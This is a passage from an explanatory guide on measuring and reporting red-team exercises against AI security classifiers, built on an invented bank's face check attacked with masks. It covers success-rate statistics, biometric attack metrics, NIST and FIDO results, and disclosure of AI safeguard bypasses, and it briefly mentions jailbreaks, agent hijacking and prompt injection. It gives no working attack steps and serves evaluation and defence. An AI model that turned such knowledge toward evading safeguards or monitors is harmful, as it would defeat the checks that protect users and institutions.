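A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The evaluator that rated harm from 1 to 5 counted 48 successes, as many as the researcher, but only 32 were the same replies. The two agreed on 1,008 of the 1,040 replies, or 96.9%. Since each called 4.6% of the replies successes, they would agree by chance on 0.046² + 0.954², or about 91.2%, of them. That gives a κ of 0.65. Across the eight evaluators, κ ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, and the yes-or-no judge with written criteria had the highest.

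Comparing success rates is not enough to check a judge. In this example, the totals matched even though a third of the judge's successes were different ones.

Finally, someone outside the pair should re-examine a sample that includes some failures, because any success a judge misses is recorded as a failure. If several automated judges are available, the replies they disagree on are a good place to look. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies. A person who read only the other 122 would have found at least 45 of the 48 hand-labelled successes. It would still be sensible to check a small random sample of the unanimous rejections, because evaluators can all miss the same successes. For automated judges, Wan and colleagues also want the report to give the prompt, the model version and the cutoff.

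### What counts as one attempt

The bank made 150 attempts with flexible masks but used only 15 masks. If the six successes came from two of them, the success rate is 4% per submission and 13% per mask. The rate per mask is closer to what a fraudster wants to know before buying one. The real app also locks after three failed tries, so the rate could instead be calculated per session of up to three tries. Each record identifies the mask as well as the submission because readers should be able to recount the results in any of these units.

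Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates involve unlike quantities or rely on poor measurements. A supplier would be comparing unlike quantities if it quoted its own rate per submission next to a competitor's rate per mask.

Repeating each attempt matters most for systems whose output varies. A language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a single run may miss an attack that works half the time. Experts at NIST who tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents suggest trying each attack more than once and looking at results for each task as well as the average. Repeating the attacks in those experiments raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

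Testers should fix the number of repeats in advance and record every run separately. Otherwise, they may be tempted to rerun only the failed attempts until they work, which would inflate the success rate. Whether the runs are independent enough to support a narrow margin of error depends on how many different objects and people they involved.

### Shared labels and flaw reports

The bank's list of ten attack types means little to anyone outside the exercise. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, provides a common vocabulary in ATLAS, its public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. If the bank adds an ATLAS label to each record, its security staff can group the results with those of other tests and look for techniques that nobody has tried.

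However, the labels are too broad to replace the bank's own types. A printed photograph and a €500 flexible mask can both be labelled as evading an AI model, even though a check may stop every photograph but few of the masks. A label also doesn't show how skilled the tester was, so a long list of labels is poor evidence of a thorough exercise. Because MITRE revises the catalogue, each record should name the edition.

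A supplier needs a flaw report rather than an attempt record. A flaw report describes one weakness and points to the attempts that revealed it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. MITRE ATLAS's form has 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's has seven. Most of the systems ask for the model's name but have no standard field for its version or for how the user reached it, though developers say they need both to fix a problem. The systems also categorize flaws and harms so differently that a report written for one doesn't translate easily to another.

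FLARE-AI, which builds on the group's 2025 work, is meant to suit both reporters and developers. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which questions follow. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several organisations at once, in a machine-readable format. The group consulted 49 experts on the design, and some security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found. But the group hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

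The bank could use such a form for the two masks that worked. It would list the version, threshold, phone model and access route, describe the weakness in a sentence, and cite the attempt numbers. It should also record whether anyone has made the flaw public. Suppliers need that information to decide what to fix first, but Longpre and colleagues found only two existing forms that include it.

### Keeping the records safe and telling the right people

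Good records explain how to defeat the face check and contain photographs and recordings of the volunteers. The invented bank therefore keeps results and reference numbers in the main log, which its auditors can read, and puts construction notes and recordings in a restricted store. Only four named people can open the store, and the bank logs who opened what. The masks stay in a locked cupboard until the last retest, when the testers destroy them.

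Collecting flaws from many organisations in one place creates a larger target. Longpre and colleagues warn that attackers could search such a collection for weaknesses that nobody has fixed. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report on its servers.

The supplier needs the details because only the supplier can change the model. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far ordinary cybersecurity disclosure methods can help with bypasses of AI model safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend that a disclosure programme has a clear scope, that the developer reviews its own system and deals with the first weaknesses before opening the programme, and that reports are easy to track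 and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. They warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that running a programme doesn't in itself make a model more secure. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, explains that good security management should come first because a developer without it may mishandle the reports it receives.

Much of this advice suits a face check, and the attempt numbers already provide the identifiers. But a tester may have nobody to report to. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches people who can help fix the problem. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. *AI Jailbreak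 Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that even people who find ways around the safeguards of leading AI models lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies. A bank has more influence than a lone researcher and should have its contract name a contact and set a deadline for replies.

The NCSC and AISI leave open how to judge a weakness without knowing the setting in which people use the model, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be. The invented bank faces the last two questions because nine other banks use the same face check. It sends the supplier the construction notes for the two successful masks and keeps the other 13 masks secret for retesting. The supplier has 30 days to warn the other banks, after which the bank may warn them itself. The bank publicly names only the attack type and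 the result, even after the supplier reports a fix, since a small change to the mask might defeat the new version too.

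## What do the counts show about how often the system fails?

The counts show how often the testers' own attempts succeeded. They predict how often later attacks will succeed only as far as those attacks resemble the ones in the exercise. To interpret the counts, a reader needs a separate success rate for each attack type, a margin of error, and the false positive rate at the threshold used in the exercise.

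The basic figure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = verified successes / valid attempts

Suppose that flexible masks got past the invented bank's face check in 30 of 150 attempts, instead of six as in the earlier examples, and that the other nine attack types never succeeded. If each submission counts as one attempt, the bank can report 30 successes in 1,500 attempts across all ten attack types, or 2%. It can also report 30 in 150, or 20%, for flexible masks alone. Both figures are correct, but they would lead a reader to very different conclusions.

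### Measures for biometric systems

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), the standard on testing for presentation attacks, defines separate measures for the component that detects false faces and for the full system, which also compares the face with a stored record. The table applies these measures to flexible masks at the invented bank. It also includes the false reject rate, an older biometric measure, because one of the other measures depends on it.

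| Measure | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks of one type that the detection component classifies as genuine | 45 of 150 attempts, or 30% |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detection component classifies as attacks | 20 of 1,000 applicants, or 2% |
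| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of impostor attacks of one type that the full system accepts | 30 of 150 attempts, or 20% |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Share of genuine users that the full system rejects | 30 of 1,000 applicants, or 3% |
| Relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) | IAPAR plus FRR at the same threshold | 20% + 3% = 23% |

In this example, 15 of the 150 attempts fooled the detection component but failed the face match, because the mask didn't look enough like the volunteer. The bank's claim is about the whole check, so it should report the IAPAR of 20%. The bank should still look at the APCER, because a fraudster with a better likeness might pass the face match in some of those 15 cases. A supplier that sells only the detection component has no IAPAR to report, and a buyer shouldn't compare its APCER with another supplier's IAPAR.

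### Why the worst attack type matters more than the average

A fraudster who learns that flexible masks work has no reason to try paper ones. Each try with a flexible mask has about a 20% chance of success, no matter how many other methods the face check stops.

The pooled rate also depends on how many attempts the testers made with each method. If the bank had made 600 attempts with flexible masks instead of 150, and a fifth of them had succeeded, the pooled rate would have risen from 2% to about 6% without any change in the face check. A supplier could lower the rate by adding more attempts with printed photographs.

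ISO illustrates the problem with two systems, each facing ten attack types 100 times. The first stops every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. The second stops 85% of each type. The first is less secure despite its better average, because anyone who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. It would be the better choice only if something prevented attackers from using that type.

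That condition matters when one attack type is much harder to carry out than the rest. ISO therefore also defines versions of APCER and IAPAR for the most successful attack type within a given attack potential. Attack potential covers the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. If the bank is worried about fraudsters who can spend €500, the success rate of a €5,000 mask belongs in the report but shouldn't be the headline figure.

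Choosing the worst of ten results introduces a bias. If all ten types had a true success rate of 2%, there would be a 57% chance that at least one showed a rate of 4% or more in 150 attempts each. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap between 0% and 20%. When the rates are close, though, the bank should test the worst type again with new masks before drawing conclusions about it.

### What 150 attempts can establish

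Another 150 attempts with flexible masks would probably not produce exactly 30 successes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated exercises. One common method is the Wilson interval. If *r* is the observed rate and *n* the number of attempts, then

interval = [*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

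The interval for 30 successes in 150 attempts is about 14% to 27%. The interval for the pooled rate of 2% is much narrower, at 1.4% to 2.8%, but that precision is of little use because the pooled rate does not describe any fraudster's chance of success.

The nine types that never succeeded need an upper limit too. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

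(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 150 attempts, the limit is 3/150, or 2%, so a result of 0 out of 150 is compatible with a face check that lets through one attack in 50. The bank would need 300 attempts without a success to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. The 2% limit applies to each type separately. For 95% confidence in all nine limits at once, the bank would have to raise each to about 3.4%.

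These calculations treat the 150 attempts as independent, but the bank used only 15 flexible masks, ten times each. If each mask always works or never works, the other nine uses add no information about flexible masks in general. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts the data are worth:

effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of uses per mask, and ρ measures how alike the results from one mask are. If results from the same mask are no more alike than results from different masks, ρ is 0 and the bank has 150 effective attempts. If every use of a mask gives the same result, ρ is 1 and the bank has only 15.

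| Result | 95% range if ρ = 0 | 95% range if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of attempts succeeded | 14% to 27% | 7% to 45% |
| No attempts succeeded | Up to 2% | Up to 18% |

For flexible masks, the attempt records should show whether success depended mainly on the mask or varied between uses of the same mask. Thirty successes could mean that three masks worked every time or that each of the 15 worked twice. The records can't settle this for a type that never succeeded, because every mask gave the same result. A bank that wants a tighter limit should pay for more masks before it pays for more uses of each.

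### Small chances over many tries

Small chances add up over repeated tries, as they did for the defence that used random numbers. If the tries are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 2%, the upper limit for a type of attack that never succeeded in the exercise, the chance is about 87%. If a check stopped all 150 attempts but its true failure rate were near that limit, a fraudster with enough tries could probably defeat it.

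The bank's lock after three failed tries reduces this risk, but at 20% per try, a fraudster with a flexible mask would still have a 49% chance of getting in before being locked out. The lock also helps only if the bank can recognize the same person trying again with a new phone and another victim's name.

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that certifies biometric products. Its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), apply the same formula to devices that let a user enrol several fingers, because each extra finger gives an impostor another chance of a false match.

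### Where the formulas fail

The formula for repeated tries assumes the tries are independent. Suppose the rate is 1% because one mask in 100 always works and the others never do. A fraudster who uses one mask 100 times still has only a 1% chance, while one who buys 100 masks has a 63% chance. A fraudster who learns from each rejection and improves his mask may do better than either. The bank can't tell from the 1% rate alone which of these cases it faces.

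Success also depends on the tester. Suppose the bank's three testers each made 50 attempts with flexible masks and succeeded 2, 4 and 24 times. The overall success rate is 20%, but the individual rates are 4%, 8% and 48%. The bank needs to know whether a fraudster could learn what the third tester did. ISO warns that another tester may get a higher or lower error rate, that training could raise it, and that a different laboratory may not be able to reproduce it.

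The hardest problem is that nobody drew the attacks at random. Random sampling needs a list to draw from, and there is no list of all possible masks. ISO notes that fingerprint testers could easily define tens of thousands of attack types from current materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still wouldn't apply to new materials.

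A confidence interval therefore covers only the chance variation in attempts of the same kind by the same people. The real uncertainty is larger, and no formula gives its size. The intervals are still worth reporting because they keep readers from treating 0 out of 150 as proof of safety, but a bank shouldn't present "up to 2%" as the highest success rate fraudsters could achieve.

### Time and cost to the first success

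For adaptive attacks, a success rate per attempt means little because the attack keeps changing. Testers can instead report the time, money and number of queries they needed before an attack first worked. These figures must also account for the testers who never succeeded.

Suppose the bank gives ten testers up to 40 hours each to get past the face check. Four succeed, after 6, 11, 20 and 31 hours. One falls ill and stops after 15 hours, and the other five use all 40 hours without succeeding. The successful testers took 17 hours on average, but this figure makes the face check look much weaker than it is because it leaves out the hours spent by the six who did not get past it.

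The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to account for patients who leave a trial early, uses the data from all ten testers. Each time a tester succeeds, the method multiplies the estimated share of testers who have not yet succeeded by the fraction of those still working who did not succeed at that moment.

| Hours | Testers still working | Estimated share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|
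| 6 | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 11 | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 20 | 7, since one left at 15 hours | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 31 | 6 | 69% × 5/6 = 57% |

An estimated 43% of such testers would succeed within 40 hours, so the bank can say only that the median time is more than 40 hours. The method assumes that testers who leave early would have been as likely to succeed as those who stay. That is reasonable for a tester who leaves because of illness, but not for one who quits because the task looks hopeless.

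The ten testers worked 283 hours for four successes, or about 71 hours per success. At €50 an hour, plus one €500 mask for each tester, the exercise cost about €4,800 per success. A fraudster wouldn't pay that for a single account worth €2,000, but once he has a design that works, the next account may cost him only another mask. The report should therefore give the cost of repeating a successful attack as well as the cost of finding it.

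These figures go out of date when better tools appear. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of even the best-defended language models. Estimates based on manual attacks may be too high for an attacker with such a tool.

### The false positive rate at the same threshold

A detector that blocks everyone has an attack success rate of zero, and a supplier can lower the rate by tightening the threshold for the red team only. The invented figures below illustrate this for flexible masks.

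| Threshold | Masks accepted (IAPAR) | Genuine applicants rejected (FRR) | Sum (RIAPAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| Above the highest possible score | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A supplier could advertise that its check accepts only 4% of masks and rejects only 3% of customers. Each figure is true at some threshold, but no single threshold gives the bank both.

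ISO added RIAPAR to the standard in 2023. ID R&D, a company that sells face-checking software, welcomed it because it gives suppliers a reason to test at a threshold that suits both security and convenience. Lower scores are better, so a detector that blocks everyone does badly, with a score of 100%. But adding the two rates gives a rejected customer the same weight as an accepted fraudster. In the table, the threshold of 0.90 has the better RIAPAR, and it would turn away 12,000 more of every 100,000 genuine applicants. The bank might reasonably prefer 0.80 with human review of doubtful cases, so it should see both rates as well as their sum.

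### NIST's evaluation of 82 detectors

The largest set of figures here comes from NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, NIST IR 8491), which tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers, submitted in January and February 2023. Each algorithm received a still image or video and had to judge whether it showed a presentation attack. NIST used about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations. It kept the images on its own computers and described only the attack types that several developers could detect well, to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test.

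All 82 algorithms were meant to detect people impersonating someone else, and 27 were also meant to detect people hiding their own identity. Ngan and colleagues reported how many attacks an algorithm missed when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, and how many genuine images it flagged when the threshold was set to miss 1% of attacks.

The table gives the miss rates for impersonation in still images when the algorithm flags 1% of genuine images. It compares the best result for each attack type with the results of one algorithm, alice-001 from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics.

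| Attack type | Attack images | Lowest miss rate of any algorithm | Miss rate of alice-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or displayed photo | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | At least 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 1% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | At least 47% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 56% |

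The alice-001 algorithm tied for first place on ordinary photo attacks but missed more than half of the Type 4 attacks at the same threshold. A buyer who saw only the photo result would not have known about this weakness. The third column combines the best results from different algorithms, so no single product a bank could have bought would have matched it across all attack types. Eight developers came first or tied for first on at least one impersonation measure. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* correctly observed that several leading developers could claim wins, so a buyer would still have to choose among them.

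The attack itself was the same in the zoomed photos, but every algorithm made more errors when the picture no longer showed the edge of the print or tablet. Part of their success had probably come from recognising that edge.

Setting a separate threshold for each attack type also hides how many genuine users a working system would reject. The algorithm cyberlink-002 wrongly flagged 1.2% of genuine images when its threshold was set to miss only 1% of Type 7 attacks, and 20.7% when it was set to miss only 1% of Type 4 attacks. A working face check has to use one threshold for both, so missing no more than 1% of any type would mean rejecting at least a fifth of genuine users.

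In one comparison, the algorithm hyperverge-002 had to flag every genuine still image to keep its miss rate within a 1% limit. The comparison used only 79 attack images, so missing even one would have exceeded the limit, and a single convincing attack may have caused the result. With videos of the same sessions, the algorithm had to flag only 7% of the genuine videos.

The system may still fail sometimes where the table shows zero. Ngan and colleagues reported a best result of 0 ± 0 for flexible masks, with the margin calculated by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. If no attack got through, none of the new samples can contain a success, so the margin is always zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the attack success rate of about 1.4% for 207 independent images, and a higher limit if many of the images show the same few masks.

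Adding together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. A bank could try combining scores from two suppliers in the same way, but it would have to measure the false positive rate again for the combination.

The evaluation covered only software that examines existing images, so it left out checks that use special cameras, flash coloured lights or ask the user to turn their head. It also didn't include injection attacks or face matching, and nobody adapted the attacks to the algorithms. The software is more than three years old, so the rankings shouldn't be used to choose a product now, but the differences in results between attack types are more lasting.

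### What a pass mark covers

The FIDO Alliance certifies remote face checks like the invented bank's. An accredited laboratory tests each product with 15 test subjects and 14 attack types, six from an easier level and eight from a harder one. To pass, a product must accept no more than 7% of the attacks of any one type and fewer than 4% of all attacks. The bank's face check would meet the overall limit because it accepted 2% of all attacks, but it would still fail because it accepted 20% of the flexible masks. For biometric components built into devices such as phones, the limit per type is 15% or 7%, depending on the level of certification.

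Under the same rules, a face check may reject genuine users at most 7% or 5% of the time, depending on the level and how it reads the identity document. The rules also limit the false accept rate to 1% or 1 in 3,000. This rate measures how often the check accepts a person who simply shows their own face under someone else's name. FIDO notes that it does not measure how well the product would withstand a dedicated attack.

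For the false accept and false reject rates, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit. For attacks, the laboratory compares the observed rate with the limit directly, which makes less allowance for chance. Ten successes in 150 attempts of one type would pass at 6.7%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. FIDO expects suppliers to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by chance, and most probably do, but a certificate can't show this.

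FIDO also requires these face checks to allow at most five tries, but recommends turning that limit off during testing. If the true success rate were 7% per try, a fraudster with five independent tries would have about a 30% chance of getting through at least once.

Actual results can be much better than the limits. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists version 9.0.3 of iProov's Dynamic Liveness with an IAPAR of 0.00%, a false reject rate of 0.14% and a false accept rate of 0.021%. The low false reject rate shows that the product didn't reach 0.00% by rejecting everyone. Readers still need the number of attempts of each type to interpret the 0.00%, because 0 successes in 150 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of 2%.

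Commercial laboratories may set other limits. According to *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (iBeta, 2022), iBeta's "Level 2" test of liveness detection used 750 presentations across five attack types, with up to $300 of materials per type, and allowed 1% of attacks to succeed. If that limit applied to the total, a system could pass with seven successful attacks even if all seven were of the same type, which would then have a success rate of almost 5%. iBeta defined the levels itself, and VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls attributing them to the ISO standard the industry's most repeated mistake.

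Suppliers may still quote limits from earlier drafts of NIST's SP 800-63-4, the current revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported in 2023 that the revision would tighten the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Like FIDO's false accept rate, the false match rate doesn't measure resistance to masks. For people logging in to existing accounts, the second public draft recommended but did not require presentation attack detection with an IAPAR below 15%, according to a quotation in comments to NIST by the face-checking company FaceTec. A supplier who cites the 15% should have to show that the final text contains it.

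FaceTec urged NIST to require an IAPAR of 0.0 instead. Without a minimum number of attempts, that requirement would be easier to meet with a smaller test. A product with a true rate of 1% has a 61% chance of recording no successful attacks in 50 attempts, but a 5% chance in 300. An upper limit on the true rate, such as 1% with 95% confidence, would be better because a supplier could meet it only by allowing enough attempts.

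Injection attacks remain the largest gap in these pass marks. FIDO requires the supplier to document its defences against them, and the laboratory checks the documents but does not have to attack the product. A face check can therefore earn a FIDO certificate with an IAPAR of zero even if no laboratory has tried to feed it a false video. FIDO says that later versions may add penetration testing. The final SP 800-63-4 contains new requirements for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

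## What do NIST and ISO/IEC documents ask for?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) suggests that organisations evaluate the security of their AI systems and document the results. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, define how it will verify and validate its systems, and keep records. An organisation could do all of this without running a red-team exercise. Neither document prescribes a red-team report, so an organisation that does run an exercise has to decide for itself what to report.

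These documents, along with laws and testing standards, make up four kinds of text that bind people in different ways. Vendors often cite them together as though they all had the same force.

| Kind of text | Examples | Who has to follow it | What happens to an organisation that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | NIST's AI RMF and its companion documents | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Nothing directly |
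| Certifiable management standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want the certificate | It fails to get the certificate, or loses it |
| Testing standard | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 | Organisations that claim to conform | Its claim is false |
| Law | The EU AI Act, DORA | Everyone within its scope | Authorities can order changes or impose fines |

Guidance from a regulator falls between a voluntary framework and a law. It may create no legal duty, but a bank has practical reasons to read it because its examiners do.

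### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function contains numbered outcomes, and most of the ones about testing are under "measure". The table lists the outcomes that matter most for a red-team exercise and applies them to the invented bank.

| Outcome | What NIST suggests | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
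| Measure 1.1 | Start with the most significant risks, and document any that the organisation won't or can't measure | Explain why the exercise left out injection attacks |
| Measure 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both | Use the outside firm |
| Measure 2.1 | Document test sets, metrics and tools | Describe the 15 masks and the criterion for success |
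| Measure 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment | Note that the testers used one phone model, with the lock after three tries switched off |
| Measure 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far this holds outside the conditions in which the developers built it | Ask whether the supplier trained the model mainly on videos replayed on tablets |
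| Measure 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Report the 1,500 fixed attempts and the adaptive exercise |
| Measure 2.13 | Evaluate whether the metrics and testing processes work | Report how often the two judges agreed, and how much ten uses of one mask add to one use |

The bank's list of exclusions satisfies the documentation part of Measure 1.1, but the measure also calls for starting with the most significant risk, which the bank probably didn't do. In the earlier example, six of 600 presentation attacks succeed in a year, which costs the bank about €12,000 if it loses €2,000 on each fraudulent account. The 400 injection attacks could cost it between nothing and €800,000, depending on how many succeed. A bank that followed Measure 1.1 would have pressed the supplier for a test version of the app before buying any masks.

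The supplier could meet Measure 1.3 with its own employees, as long as they hadn't been front-line developers of the face check. The control on independent penetration testers in NIST's SP 800-53 is stricter about conflicts of interest. So a vendor that cites NIST to support its "independent assessment" should name the document it means.

Under Manage 1.4 of the framework, organisations also document the risks that remain after a test, both for the people who acquire a system and for those who use it. For the supplier, that would mean telling all ten client banks that some flexible masks still get through.

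None of this is compulsory. NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and organisations may choose which categories to apply. Measure 2.7, the outcome on security, is a single sentence that doesn't mention red-teaming.

### The Playbook and the profile for generative AI

Red-teaming appears in the Playbook, which suggests ways to achieve each of the framework's outcomes and is also voluntary. *MEASURE-2.7*, a copy of the relevant Playbook entry on the security-controls site myctrl.tools, lists ten suggested actions. One is to use red-team exercises to test a system under adversarial or stress conditions, examine how it fails, and find out whether it can return to normal. Another is to document the results, including the range of conditions tested. A third is to use the exercises to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance, which is the main reason for a bank to test a product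 it has bought.

The Playbook also suggests tracking metrics such as red-teaming activities, the frequency of anomalous events, downtime, incident response times and time-to-bypass. Of these, only time-to-bypass measures how hard an attacker has to work, but the entry doesn't define it. In the earlier example of ten testers, the four who got past the face check took 17 hours on average, while the median for all ten was more than 40 hours. A supplier could report either figure as its time-to-bypass. It could also measure from when a tester first submits a mask and leave out the weeks spent making it. Anyone who reports this metric should say when timing started and how the calculation treated testers who never succeeded.

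The Playbook also suggests security audits of third parties, and it lists a third party's failure to provide relevant security information as a possible sign of risk. The invented bank recorded its supplier's refusal to give access to the model as a limit on scope. Under the Playbook's advice, the bank should also include the refusal in its risk assessment of the supplier.

NIST published more detailed advice in July 2024 in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images or other content. Under Measure 2.7, the profile suggests red-teaming to assess resilience to attacks including prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction. Under Measure 1.3, it suggests checking that the people who run such exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model. It also advises organisations to analyse red-team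 results further before using them to make decisions, since the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise.

This profile suits a filter on a language model much better than a face check. The hypothetical fraudsters may use generative AI to make deepfakes, but the system that has to stop them is a classifier. The bank can use the profile's ideas about who should test, but most of the attacks it lists are of no use for testing a face check against masks.

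### NIST documents under revision

NIST has announced that it is revising the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's outcomes on security testing don't mention these subjects, so they may stay the same, although NIST could revise them anyway. Until the new version appears, a reference to the AI RMF means version 1.0, from 2023.

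*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Its three focus areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A security classifier can belong to all three. The invented bank's face check, for example, is an AI system that needs protection, it is part of the bank's defences, and some of the people attacking it use deepfakes. NIST is also preparing "overlays" that adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to AI systems. These may eventually matter more to testers than the profile, because controls are easier to audit than the profile's suggestions.

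### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation develops or uses AI. ISO and IEC don't certify organisations themselves. A separate certification body audits an organisation's practices against the standard and issues a certificate if its auditors are satisfied.

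The certificate therefore covers how an organisation works within a stated scope, not how well any product resists attack. That scope may not include the product in question. If the invented supplier also sells software that reads identity documents, its certificate could apply only to that business.

The main text of the standard sets requirements for every certified organisation, and Annex A lists controls. An organisation compares its own measures with this list and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has adopted and why it left out the others. The following clauses and controls matter most to a red team.

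| Clause or control | What it requires | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2, risk assessment | Assess AI risks by a defined process, at planned intervals and when significant changes occur | How seriously to rate the risk of evasion |
| Clause 9.2, internal audit | Audit the management system at planned intervals, using objective and impartial auditors | Whether anyone attacks the product |
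| Control A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document the measures to use, and criteria for their use | Whether to include red-teaming, and what result is good enough |
| Control A.6.2.7, technical documentation | Decide what documentation users, partners, authorities and others need, and provide it | Whether customers see the test results |
| Control A.6.2.8, event logs | Decide when the system should record events, which must at least include the time when it is in use | Whether testers record their own attempts |

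The internal audit checks whether the organisation follows its own processes and the standard. It is easy to mistake for an independent test because its auditors must be impartial. At the supplier, the auditors might confirm that engineers completed every test in the plan for version 4.2. They could find nothing wrong even if the plan covered only printed photographs.

Suppose the supplier learns that flexible masks get past its check in 20% of attempts. It records the risk, judges it acceptable because such masks are expensive, has a manager approve the decision, and schedules a review for the following year. An auditor might question the reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the supplier could well keep its certificate.

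The certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a supplier that has defined its tests and assigned responsibility for them should at least have records to show. The control on event logs also gives the bank logs to compare with its testers' records. But a buyer has to ask for the records and logs, since the certificate doesn't include them.

### ISO/IEC's testing standards

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TS 42119-2, November 2025) explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Unlike NIST's framework, it contains requirements, marked by the word "shall". Testers must follow the test processes in Part 2 of the 29119 series and produce the documentation described in Part 3.

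In this risk-based approach, testers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem would be, and combine the two into a level of exposure. They rank the risks by exposure and choose a treatment for each, which may be a test, a review of data or documents, or something other than testing. ISO/IEC treats this ranking as the main reason for choosing one test over another.

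This would be a problem for the invented bank for the same reason as Measure 1.1, since injection attacks may carry far more exposure than paper masks. Risk-based testing allows the bank to leave a risk untested if it deals with the risk in another way and records that decision as a treatment. For example, staff could review every application from a phone that might be running altered software. The lack of a test version from the supplier would not count as a treatment, because it is a reason for delay and does not reduce the risk.

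The specification also adds two levels of testing to the usual ones for software. Data quality testing examines the data developers use to produce a model, and model testing examines the model itself before they integrate it with other components. ISO/IEC considers it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically to monitor the model in production. But rerunning the same tests on an unchanged model reveals little about new attacks.

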